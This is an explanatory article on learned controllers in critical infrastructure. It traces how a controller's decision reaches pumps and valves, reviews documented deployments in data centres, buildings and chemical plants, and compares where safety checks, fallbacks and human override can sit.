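# Learned controllers in critical infrastructure: from decision to actuator, and where the safety check belongs

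## What lies between a learned controller and the machinery it controls?

A learned controller is a program that decides how a plant should run by following a rule trained on data, whereas an ordinary controller follows a rule written by an engineer. The plant may be a waterworks, a power station, a gas network, a refinery or the cooling system of a data centre. The program outputs only a number, such as a flow, temperature or pressure. Other computers, a network, often a human operator and sometimes a separate safety system stand between that number and the pump or valve that moves. This chain is the command path.

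Engineers call the equipment between a learned controller and the machinery it controls operational technology (OT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. NIST says this equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computing, so a new learned controller will usually join a plant whose other parts are much older.

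"Critical infrastructure" has no single boundary. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists sixteen sectors, including energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, dams, nuclear plants, transport, food, communications and information technology, as well as sectors with less heavy machinery, such as financial services. The list classifies sectors but does not determine whether a particular pump is critical in law. Data-centre cooling has no separate entry, though the communications and information technology sectors depend on it. The sectors also depend on one another. In an example from NIST, the operators of a power grid lose a microwave link and can no longer monitor their equipment. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance can cascade into a blackout that affects refineries, water treatment and pipelines.

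### The feedback loop and the layer above it

Most automatic control uses a feedback loop, which is called closed-loop control. A sensor measures some property of the process, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and works out a correction. An actuator (a valve, pump, fan, breaker or heater) carries out the correction, the process changes, and the sensor reports the new value. In open-loop control, the output follows established settings and isn't corrected using measurements. In manual mode, people do all the controlling.

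The usual controller in such a loop is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Åström and Hägglund (2019) of Lund University explain that its output combines three terms, one each for the present error, past errors and the error that a straight-line extrapolation predicts. Their educated guess is that engineers install billions of control loops a year.

A PID loop can hold a setpoint but cannot choose one. In the slower supervisory layer above it, software or an operator picks the setpoints that the local controllers then reach. According to lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), the lower layer handles fast control, rejects local disturbances and tracks the setpoints from above, which allows the upper layer to work slowly. The upper layer loses no freedom, because it can move the valve indirectly by changing the setpoint. A program that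 only picks setpoints therefore still controls the plant, within whatever range the local controllers accept.

Some accounts divide the hierarchy more finely. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes four tiers. Field devices form the base. Above them, regulatory controllers each keep one variable within its limits. Advanced process control comes next and accounts for how a set of variables affects the performance of one process unit. Production control is at the top. For tracing a single command downwards, the upper two tiers make up the supervisory layer. The loops' cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST.

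### The devices and their levels

The local controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that engineers program for tasks such as logic, timing, counting and PID control. It repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its actuators. At remote sites, a remote terminal unit (RTU) can do much the same work, communicating with the control centre by radio or another long-distance link.

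Local controllers seldom work alone in a large plant. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates them on one site, such as a refinery or a power station, through a supervisory controller that sends them setpoints and requests data. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does the same for equipment spread over a wide area, such as water mains, pipelines and power lines. Its control centre polls the remote sites at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends new setpoints as required. Electricity supply needs both systems. A DCS runs the power station and must exchange data with the grid's SCADA system so that generation matches demand.

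Operators and engineers work with all this through a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI). It shows the current state and history of the process and lets them change setpoints and adjust the controllers.

An independent safety system, called a safety instrumented system, runs alongside the control system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate, with no connection to the control system, but NIST notes that some modern products combine control and safety functions or let them communicate.

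The Purdue model is the common map for placing these devices. Purdue University developed it in the early 1990s to describe how industrial control systems and business networks should relate, and it has six levels. The table follows the account in *The Purdue Model*, by Stephen Mathezer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries.

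| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Place in the command path |
|---|---|---|
| 5: Enterprise networks | Company-wide email, personnel and customer systems | Normally none |
| 4: Business networks | Office workstations, local file servers | Normally none |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Site data archives, alarm servers, analytic systems, operator screens | Supervisory layer |
| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA and DCS software, operator screens for one process | Supervisory layer |
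| 1: Local controllers | PLCs, RTUs | Local controller |
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Measurement and physical action |

The border between operational technology and ordinary office computing runs between Levels 3 and 4. Companies once kept the two sides disconnected. Mathezer writes that this is rare today because businesses want live data from their plants, and that cloud services make the physical boundary even less clear. The levels still sort equipment by function, and by that measure a program in a distant data centre that picks setpoints for a pump performs a Level 2 or 3 function.

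Mathezer's version of the Purdue model does not give the independent safety system its own level. He lists the inclusion of safety systems as one advantage of a newer SANS reference model that builds on Purdue. By function, the safety system's sensors and actuators belong at Level 0 and its logic at Level 1, the same levels as the ordinary controls but separate from them.

### What makes a controller "learned"

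CISA defines machine learning systems as those that learn from data and make predictions or decisions without explicit programming. It contrasts them with conventional automation such as ladder logic, in which engineers write out a PLC's rules one by one. The agencies' examples of AI in plants include small pre-trained models at Level 1 that detect anomalies or balance loads, models at Level 2 that detect early signs of equipment faults, and models at Level 3 that forecast maintenance or make recommendations to operators. They place large language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5. Most of these systems monitor or advise, whereas a learned controller outputs commands.

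Reinforcement learning is one way to build such a controller. The program tries out control actions, on the real process or on a model of it, observes what each one costs, and adjusts its rule so that the total cost falls. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe the process by an equation of the form

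xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ)

where xₜ is the state of the plant at step t (its temperatures, levels and concentrations), uₜ is the control action and dₜ stands for disturbances and other uncertain quantities. Training searches for a policy, which is a mapping from states to actions, that makes the expected sum of costs over all steps as small as possible. Because the policy answers to the state, it can respond when a disturbance pushes the plant off course; a fixed sequence of actions, planned in advance, cannot.

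This formulation requires the state to stay within its safety limits with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. Bloor and colleagues add that the standard framework for training under constraints typically satisfies those constraints only on average, and that this is typically not enough for engineering systems. A policy can therefore do well in training and still propose a command that takes the plant past a limit.

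Like a learned controller, model predictive control, long established in process plants, chooses actions by computer, but it optimises over an explicit model of the process at each step. Where engineers supplied the model and the objective, it is not a learned controller. Some designs combine the two approaches. Bloor and colleagues cite one in which a reinforcement-learning program keeps updating the model that a predictive controller uses, and another in which such a program sets the schedule that a predictive controller then carries out. A learned controller may finish its training before it reaches the plant or continue to adapt there.

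NIST's 2023 guide may soon cover such systems in more detail. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide and proposed new or expanded guidance on artificial intelligence and machine learning in operational technology.

### A tank with fixed numbers

In a hypothetical water system, a pump fills a tank and consumers draw from it at a steady rate. Every five minutes a learned controller reads the level, chooses an inflow and sends it to a PLC as a setpoint. The PLC adjusts the pump until the flow meter shows the chosen value. The meter, the level sensor and the pump are at Level 0, the PLC is at Level 1, and the learned controller runs at Level 2 with the SCADA software and the operator screen. A separate safety system has its own level sensor, its own logic and its own breaker in the pump's power supply.

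| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cross-section of the tank | 50 m² |
| Inflow | 0 to 0.5 m³/s |
| Outflow | 0.2 m³/s |
| Fastest rise of the level | 0.006 m/s |
| Operating limit | 5.0 m |
| Independent trip stops the pump | 5.3 m |
| Overflow | 5.5 m |
| Time between decisions (hold period) | 5 minutes |
| Time the pump takes to stop | 10 s |

The fastest rise follows from the first three rows. At full inflow the tank gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m³ of water each second, and 0.3 m³ over 50 m² is 0.006 m. For a whole hold period of 300 seconds, with inflow q and starting level h, the new level is

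h + (300/50) × (q − 0.2) = h + 6(q − 0.2)

An inflow of 0.2 m³/s keeps the level steady. Full inflow raises it by 1.8 m before the next decision, and a stopped pump lets it fall by 1.2 m.

Suppose the water is at 4.0 m and the learned controller commands full inflow. If nothing intervenes, the level passes the operating limit after 167 seconds and reaches the rim after 250, which is 50 seconds before the controller's next decision. The independent trip would act after 217 seconds, at 5.3 m. Even if the pump ran at full flow for the 10 seconds it takes to stop, the water would rise only another 0.06 m, to 5.36 m, which is 0.14 m below the rim.

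### Four places for a safety check

A safety check is any mechanism that determines whether a proposed command may go ahead unchanged. In the tank, as in most plants with this layout, the check can sit in four places, and a plant may use several of them at once.

1. **Inside the learned controller.** The check is part of the same program that makes the decision. The tank's controller might, for example, rule out high inflows whenever the level is already high, before it issues any setpoint.
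2. **At the sender, in the supervisory layer.** Separate software examines the command before it leaves for the PLC. It could apply the formula above to predict the level five minutes ahead and compare the result with 5.0 m.
3. **In the local controller.** The PLC examines the setpoint when it arrives. It can also go on comparing the measured level with the limit in every cycle, and throttle the pump in the middle of a hold period.
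4. **In the independent safety system.** This system does not need to receive the command at all. It measures the water, and at 5.3 m it cuts the pump's power, whatever inflow the learned controller, the operator or the PLC has asked for.

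## How much control have learned controllers been given in real plants?

The two deployments with the fullest technical accounts are in a pair of building cooling plants and a research factory. In both, the program writes setpoints, as the one in the tank does, and local controllers operate the equipment. Elsewhere, programs only advise, except in one chemical plant, where a program positions valves itself.

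Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, sorts AI for plants along the same lines. In what it calls operational support, the program proposes target values to a person. A program with more authority enters the target values itself, and ordinary control loops adjust the equipment to reach them. In autonomous control, the program sets the manipulated variable, the quantity a control loop would normally adjust, such as how far a valve is open.

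The difference is how much the equipment below the learned controller can correct. In the tank, the PLC holds the inflow at the value the learned controller sets. If the controller set the pump's speed instead, a pressure change in the pipe would alter the flow, and nothing would correct it until the next decision, up to five minutes later.

### Google's data centres, from advice to direct control

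In 2016 Google described a system, built with the AI company DeepMind, that recommended settings for cooling its data centres. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on stored sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness, which is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations would not break an operating limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. Google tested the system at a live data centre, switching the recommendations on and off, and reported that they cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent.

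By 2018 the program was acting directly, partly because operators had found the recommendations laborious to carry out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a program in the cloud that takes a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes. It predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, picks the best combination that satisfies its safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. They do not say whether these "actions" are setpoints or actuator positions. Their account lists eight safeguards:

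- **Two-layer verification.** The cloud program vets its choice against constraints that the operators defined. The local control system then checks the instructions against constraints of its own.
- **Uncertainty estimation.** The program estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- **Continuous monitoring.** The system watches for violations of the safety constraints while the program is in control.
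- **Automatic failover.** If a violation occurs, the system switches to a neutral state.
- **Smooth transfer.** The switch happens gradually, so that it does not jolt the equipment.
- **Constant communication.** The cloud program and the site stay in contact.
- **Rules as backup.** Conventional on-site rules take over whenever the program leaves control.
- **Human override.** Operators can exit AI control at any time, and their commands supersede the program's.

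Two-layer verification puts one check at the sender and another at the site, so a fault in the cloud software alone would not necessarily defeat both. The uncertainty estimate is a weaker protection because it comes from the same program it is meant to check. None of the eight protections is an independent safety system. The cooling equipment may well have one, but Gamble and Gao do not include it in their case for safety.

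Gamble and Gao report a 12 percent improvement in energy use per ton of cooling at launch, rising to around 30 percent over nine months, compared with performance before AI control. Their graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which smooths out the seasons. Because they compare the sites with their own past, other changes to equipment or working practice could account for part of the gain. Comparing the 30 percent with the 40 percent from 2016 does not show how much direct control added, because the two tests measured different things. They also say that they deliberately kept the program within a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

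Sources differ on whether this program should be called reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source establishes that the controller used it rather than predictive control. The 2018 account leaves room for that doubt, since it describes networks that predict and a procedure that selects the action with the best prediction. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), by a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, describes its own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label matters little for the question of control, because the program learned from data how its actions affect the plant and acted on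 what it had learned without waiting for approval.

### Setpoints, with the old controller standing by

The work with Trane is the best-documented successor to the earlier work described in the two Google accounts. Luo and colleagues ran two cooling plants, one for a university campus and one for a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, their program read 50 measurements and chose 12 values, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands for equipment such as chillers, which cool the water. Trane's rule-based controller normally made these choices. The team modified the building management system, the local control system in these buildings, so that it could switch safely between the program and Trane's controller.

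The program had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could always meet the first set by proposing only commands within the limits, but it could only predict whether the readings would stay within theirs. The building management system then ran safety checks and could modify a command before passing it to the equipment. According to Rawat, control went back to the rule-based controller when no safe action remained.

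The constraints were hard to write down because facility managers, who can judge whether a given situation is acceptable, had never before needed to list every limit in mathematical form. Some combinations of limits left the program with no permissible action, and the team had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary. Other limits on sensor readings were so tight that the old controller broke them too. In one of the experiments, the learned controller met these limits most of the time, about as often as the old one did.

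The program retrained every day on all the data so far, and it sometimes chose an action with a less certain outcome to learn from the result. This gave it the unusual freedom to experiment on occupied buildings, though only with actions that met its constraints. The team withheld one decision from it, the order in which the chillers take turns, because operators could change that order only every few weeks, while the program's other choices took effect within minutes or hours.

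To measure the savings, the team switched between the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after every switch so that one controller's effects were not counted as the other's. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand. The gains were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines ran near capacity and the program had fewer choices. Rawat describes the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout.

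A similar arrangement did less well in a test at the ETA Research Factory, an industrial testbed in Germany, which Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. The program ran a heating network with a gas boiler, a heat store and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity. Every 180 seconds it chose one of three states for each of these four components, such as off or one of two setpoints. Its commands overwrote the rule-based supervisory control on a PLC, but the PLC still sequenced the pumps and valves and regulated temperature.

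A fallback restored the rule-based controller whenever the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left a set range (45 to 85 °C during production). The learned controller resumed once the temperature was back in range. It had trained entirely in simulation, where it outperformed the rule-based controller on most measures, but it did worse on most measures in the real network.

| Measure | Simulation (90 days), rules | Simulation, learned | Real network (3 days), rules | Real network, learned |
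|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Runtime of the heat and power units (h; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The learned controller cut costs by 18 percent in simulation, but in the real network costs were almost 4 percent higher than under the rules. It kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never ran the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues attribute this partly to missing forecasts of prices and demand and to how they had weighted the program's goals. They also point to the simulator, although they had calibrated it to within 6 percent of the measured electrical energy and 5 percent of the gas energy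 over two days. The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

The result does show that a controller can serve its customers badly for a long time without triggering the safety fallback. The network was supposed to deliver heat at 70 °C during production, but the fallback acted only when the middle of the buffer tank fell below 45 °C. The two temperatures come from different heights in the tank, but the gap between them is wide enough to allow this.

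### Valve positions in a chemical plant

The clearest industrial case of a learned controller operating valves directly comes from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. Neither the PID loops nor the plant's advanced process control could manage two important valves, so operators set them by hand.

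Yokogawa gave both valves to a reinforcement-learning program called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The program had to hold the liquid in the column at a steady level, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the plant, reported that all the product met the required standard and that the program needed monitoring but essentially no intervention.

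The AI controlled only two valves, but it did so directly. Its commands passed through the plant's existing DCS, which kept its interlocks (mechanisms that block an operation unless set conditions hold) and worked alongside the emergency shutdown equipment. The plant's staff told Yokogawa that they could simply stop the program and return to normal DCS operation, but the operators hesitated to do so. One staff member recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

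A revised version took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, had officially adopted it. Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes the program as still in use and holding the level within 5 percent of its target. The staff hope to reach 2 percent. Yokogawa puts the reduction in steam at 40 percent, but does not explain how this estimate separates the program's effect from other changes at the plant.

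Aramco and Yokogawa have since commissioned several FKDPP programs at a much larger site, the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, in the unit that uses an amine solvent to remove acid gases from the raw gas. *AI agency*, a trade-press article in Engineer Live, reports preliminary results of 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use, and fewer manual interventions. The programs work through the plant's DCS, and its safety and interlock functions remain in place. The article does not specify whether the programs write valve positions or setpoints, so Fadhili is evidence that companies are using learned control in more places, but not necessarily that they are giving it more direct authority.

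The Fadhili project began with a detailed simulator of the plant, on which the programs trained. A simulator is a model, so this seems to conflict with Engineer Live's statement that the programs find their strategies without predefined models. Engineer Live also says they can adapt to situations outside their training. Yokogawa is more cautious in its own definition, saying only that such a program can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", and it gives no measure of that extent.

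Operators of research machines have given learned controllers more control. In 2022 a learned policy directly set the voltages of the magnetic coils in TCV, an experimental fusion device in Switzerland. TCV has no customers to supply, so its engineers can accept a failed run more easily than engineers at a refinery or a waterworks can. The experiment showed that a learned policy can drive actuators without a conventional controller in between, but it provides little evidence about whether the owner of a working plant should permit this.

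### Power stations and the grid

Power companies have tried learned control too, mostly in the machinery around the grid. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects the public cases. In Dubai, the utility DEWA and Siemens Energy developed a gas turbine tuner, installed on four turbines, that uses a simulated copy of the turbine and reinforcement learning to optimise turbine inlet temperature and reduce emissions. The review says the tuner could lower nitrogen oxide emissions and reduce seasonal retuning, but gives no measured reduction.

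DeepThermal, a system for coal-fired power stations in China, was installed in four large plants. Its developers trained it on one to two years of operating records covering more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables, then tested it at three load settings for 60 to 90 minutes each. The largest increases in combustion efficiency at those settings were 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percent. Gains this small can be worthwhile in a plant that burns coal all day, but such short tests cannot show that they last. Su and colleagues do not specify whether DeepThermal's outputs went straight to the equipment or through an operator.

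The review's remaining cases are buildings. Pilot tests at small data centres of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS cut annual electricity use by nearly 12 percent. At a 15,000 m² commercial building in Northern Europe, spending on heating, ventilation and air conditioning fell by 54 percent after learned controllers took over in 2020.

Su and colleagues conclude that companies have so far used these methods in low-risk, small-scale systems. Four large coal plants don't fit that description well, though tuning combustion for an hour is a modest task. For the grid, they find that researchers work mainly in simulation because testing on a live network poses serious safety problems. They consider learned control unsuitable for protective relays, which must isolate a fault within milliseconds, and for core dispatch, the decisions about which power stations supply the grid. A learned controller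 may occasionally break a constraint there, and established methods offer stronger assurance.

### How plants hand over control

Engineers tend to give a learned controller authority in steps. In shadow running, it computes commands from live data, but nobody carries them out. In the advice stage, a person carries them out. The controller then sends commands directly to the equipment within narrow limits, which engineers widen as they gain confidence. No single deployment is documented as following the whole sequence, and some skip parts of it.

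At Yokkaichi, the program wrote directly to the valves only after several stages of testing. Yokogawa first trained it on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then compared its behaviour, including how it handled problems, with past operating records. Next they ran it on live data and checked whether control was stable, whether the product stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. During this evaluation, operators typed the program's valve settings into the distributed control system (DCS).

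Google first used its system for advice, then gave it direct control within narrow limits that the company intended to widen. At Fadhili, engineers started the program in one part of the gas-treatment unit and extended it part by part. The controller at the German factory took a shorter route, from simulation to closed-loop control with a fallback in place.

In some new plants, the systems are still designed to advise people rather than control the plant. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy describes one example in the trade magazine POWER. Aker BP is building Yggdrasil, a group of three oil and gas platforms off Norway, and plans to start it up in 2027. Siemens Energy and Aker BP are developing systems that give recommendations to planners and operators. In the long term, they aim to start the platforms at the press of a button, but Koch insists that human operators must retain final authority.

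Shadow running doesn't show what would happen if the learned controller's settings were applied. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with their historical data, which came from a rule-based controller that seldom varied its settings. Models trained on this data often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, without using the settings. Their predictions were still good because the settings in the data hardly changed, but such models are useless for control because they can't predict the effect of a different setting.

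The team therefore tested whether the models had captured cause and effect before relying on them. In one test, they took a moment when the chillers' setpoint was 42 °F, used the model to predict how energy use would change if the setpoint moved half a degree up or down, and compared the prediction with what engineering knowledge led them to expect. Shadow mode cannot replace this kind of test, because the plant does not follow the program's commands. If the tank's controller proposed full inflow in shadow mode while the PLC held inflow at 0.2 m³/s, the log would record the proposal but not how it would have changed the water level.

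Narrow limits make the first closed-loop trials safer by slowing the effects of a mistake. Suppose the tank's engineers restrict the learned controller to inflows between 0.1 and 0.3 m³/s. The level can then change by at most 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 m in a hold period, whereas full inflow would raise it by 1.8 m. If the level starts at or below 4.4 m, it cannot pass the 5.0 m operating limit before the next decision. Three successive decisions at 0.3 m³/s would still add 1.8 m, but the operator would have 15 minutes to notice the rise instead of five. However, the controller can no longer fill the tank quickly when that would be useful.

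### Who did the measuring

Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare outside a few areas such as robotics, and that few are adequately documented. Most of the evidence on industrial plants comes from the people who built or sold the controllers.

| Deployment | What the program writes | Interval | Checks and fallback | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Advice | Not stated | Predicted limits; operators carry out each step | Google |
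| Google, 2018 | "Actions" of unstated type | 5 min | Checks in the cloud and on site; operators or on-site rules take over | Google and DeepMind staff |
| Trane buildings, 2022 | 12 setpoints and on/off commands | 5 min | Building system can modify commands; rule-based controller takes over | DeepMind, Google and Trane staff |
| Yokkaichi, since 2022 | Positions of two valves | Not stated | Interlocks and emergency shutdown; staff can return to DCS control | Yokogawa and the plant's owners |
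| Fadhili | Not stated | Not stated | Interlocks and DCS | Trade press |
| Coal plants in China | Combustion settings | Not stated | Safety constraints in training | Review by Su and colleagues |
| ETA Research Factory, 2026 | Setpoints and on/off commands for four components | 3 min | Rule-based controller takes over outside temperature limits | University and institute researchers |

Only the Trane and ETA tests include a detailed comparison with a conventional controller on the same equipment. The Trane tests found savings of 9 and 13 percent in buildings, and the ETA test found a small loss in a factory. The largest claimed savings, 30, 40 and 54 percent, come with much less detail about the comparison, which is a reason to treat them cautiously. But the plants differ widely, and some of the less detailed reports also claim modest savings, such as the 5 percent cut in electricity at Fadhili,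 so these results don't show that better measurement leads to smaller savings. Even the ETA researchers were testing their own controller, but they had no product to sell and published a disappointing result.

There is even less evidence about safety. Luo and colleagues report how often their program kept sensor readings within limits. Gamble and Gao do not report how many failovers occurred or how many commands the local system rejected, and Yokogawa does not report how many times interlocks activated at Yokkaichi. Without these counts, an outsider cannot tell whether the learned controller behaved well or the checks behind it often intervened.

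Even with perfect records, a short trial could not establish that dangerous commands are rare. If they occur at a constant average rate and none occurs in n hours, the 95 percent upper bound on that rate is about 3/n per hour. The run at Yokkaichi lasted 35 days, or 840 hours. If it had produced no dangerous commands, the upper bound would still have been one every 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. A full year without one would lower the bound to about one every four months.

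## How does a decision become an actuator signal?

A learned controller's decision starts as a bare number and ends as electrical power to a motor. In between, several programs convert the number, limit it and copy it from one device to another, and a mistake at any step can change its meaning. Suppose the water in the tank is at 4.0 m, the inflow is 0.2 m³/s, and the learned controller decides to let the tank fill a little.

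### From network output to setpoint

The last layer of a neural network often produces a value between −1 and 1. Ordinary software then has to turn this into a flow. In the tank, −1 stands for a stopped pump and 1 for full inflow, so the conversion is

q = 0.25 × (a + 1)

where a is the network's output and q is the inflow in m³/s. An output of 0.04 becomes 0.26 m³/s.

A program that picks from a list needs a lookup to turn its choice into a command. The program that Lademann and colleagues describe for the German research factory outputs 0, 1 or 2 for each component. An output of 0 means "off" for the boiler but "discharge" for the heat store.

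The software then usually applies two limits. A clamp replaces a value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. Here the range is 0 to 0.5, so 0.26 passes unchanged. A rate limit restricts the change from one command to the next. If the tank's engineers allow a change of at most 0.05 m³/s per decision, the command becomes 0.25 m³/s, which should bring the water to 4.3 m by the next decision.

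The Trane buildings had limits of both kinds. Luo and colleagues let their program set a chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F, in multiples of a fixed step. They also kept chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Similarly, a heat and power unit at the German factory had to run for at least three hours once started.

### From setpoint to moving water

The sender now writes the command into the PLC's memory. Under Modbus, a simple and very common industrial protocol from 1979, that memory consists of 16-bit registers, each holding a whole number from 0 to 65,535. A register cannot store a unit or a decimal point, so engineers at both ends have to agree on a scale. In the tank example, one count means one litre per second, so 0.25 m³/s is written as 250. Other systems write to a tag, a named variable that can hold a decimal number.

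The PLC may run its cycle ten times a second, and each pass is called a scan. On the first scan after the write, the PLC reads 250 from the register, converts it back to 0.25 m³/s and passes it to the PID loop as the new setpoint. The loop compares the setpoint with the measured flow of 0.2 m³/s and speeds up the pump until the two match.

Suppose they agree at 60 percent of full speed. (Half the flow can take more than half the speed, because the pump must also lift the water.) The PLC sends this speed to the pump's drive as an electric current. On the usual scale, 4 milliamps (mA) stands for 0 percent and 20 mA for 100 percent, so the current is

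4 + 16 × 0.60 = 13.6 mA

The drive reads the current and supplies the motor at the matching frequency, which is 30 Hz if full speed is 50 Hz. Many plants instead use a fieldbus, a digital network that carries the speed as a number and can also report the drive's faults.

The flow meter sends the measured flow back to the PLC as a current. Its range is 0 to 0.5 m³/s, so it reports 0.25 m³/s as 12 mA. The scale starts at 4 mA so that a cut wire, which carries no current, does not look like a reading of zero. This helps only if the PLC's program treats a very low current as a fault. If the program just applies the scale, 0 mA becomes a flow of −0.125 m³/s. That is far below the setpoint, so the PID loop drives the pump to full speed.

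A loop can also reach its setpoint without producing the intended result. Luo and colleagues found a chiller whose own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. With a setpoint of 45 °F, the chiller delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. Their program learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F, the highest temperature allowed. This saved energy, but if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same command would have put the water 2 °F over the limit until the program learned the new relationship.

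### A wrong scale factor

Suppose a programmer updates the supervisory software to write flows in cubic metres per hour, a common unit for pumps. The PLC still interprets the value as litres per second. The learned controller commands 0.25 m³/s, as before, and a check at the sender approves it. The software converts this to 900 m³/h and writes 900 to the register. The PLC reads this as 900 litres per second, or 0.9 m³/s, which is more than the pump can deliver.

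The result now depends on how the PLC treats an out-of-range value. If it clamps the value to 0.5 m³/s, the pump runs at full flow, and only the independent trip prevents an overflow. If it rejects the value and keeps the old setpoint of 0.2 m³/s, the level stays at 4.0 m. Clamping is reasonable for a value slightly over the limit, but a value almost twice the maximum probably comes from a fault, so the PLC should reject it and raise an alarm.

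Smaller commands are harder to catch because the misread value can fall within the pump's range. Suppose the setpoint was 0.15 m³/s when the faulty update took effect, and the learned controller then commands 0.1 m³/s to lower the water from 4.0 to 3.4 m. The software writes 360, the PLC reads it as 0.36 m³/s, which the pump can deliver, and the water rises to 4.96 m instead. A rate limit in the PLC would catch the jump from 0.15 to 0.36 m³/s, but one at the sender would miss it because it checks the command before the conversion.

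The operator's screen may not reveal the error either. If the same software reads the measured flow as 360 m³/h, it displays 0.1 m³/s, as commanded. The water level is an independent check because its measurement does not pass through the faulty conversion. After one minute the level should have fallen by 12 cm, but it has risen by 19 cm.

Modbus does not protect against this. It has an "illegal data value" error code, but Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) restricts the code to badly formed requests and explicitly excludes register values that the application would not expect. Newer protocols can publish a value's unit alongside it, but this helps only if the receiving software reads and uses the unit.

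Luo and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in the data from their buildings, where some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. Engineers also made several revisions during the experiment to the software that turned the program's actions into raw equipment commands. After any such revision, it makes sense to send a few known values through the whole path and compare them with what the equipment does.

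### What changes when a command crosses a network

A network can deliver a message late, twice, out of order or not at all. Someone may also alter a message on the way, or send a false one.

A sender that gets no reply can't tell whether the device carried out the command. Under Modbus-IDA's rules, a device that receives a damaged request doesn't reply, and the sender waits until it times out. But the device may also have carried out the command, with only the reply lost. The sender can safely repeat "set the inflow to 0.25 m³/s", because a second copy changes nothing, but repeating "raise the inflow by 0.05 m³/s" might raise it twice. Commands should therefore give the final value wherever possible.

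Even a reply that reports success may not confirm that the value reached the device. OPC UA is a standard that lets equipment and software from different makers exchange data. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write*, part of that standard, a server normally replies only after it has written the value to the device or established that it cannot. Sometimes the server can confirm only that the value reached an intermediate system. It then returns a special success code, and a program that checks only for success or failure will miss the warning.

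Measurements carry similar codes. The OPC Foundation's *7 Data Access specific usage of Services* lists codes for a value outside its defined range, a sensor at its limit and a simulated value. The foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* requires the receiving program to check the code before using any result, and never to use a result marked bad. A learned controller that reads only the number and ignores the code could base a decision on a simulated water level.

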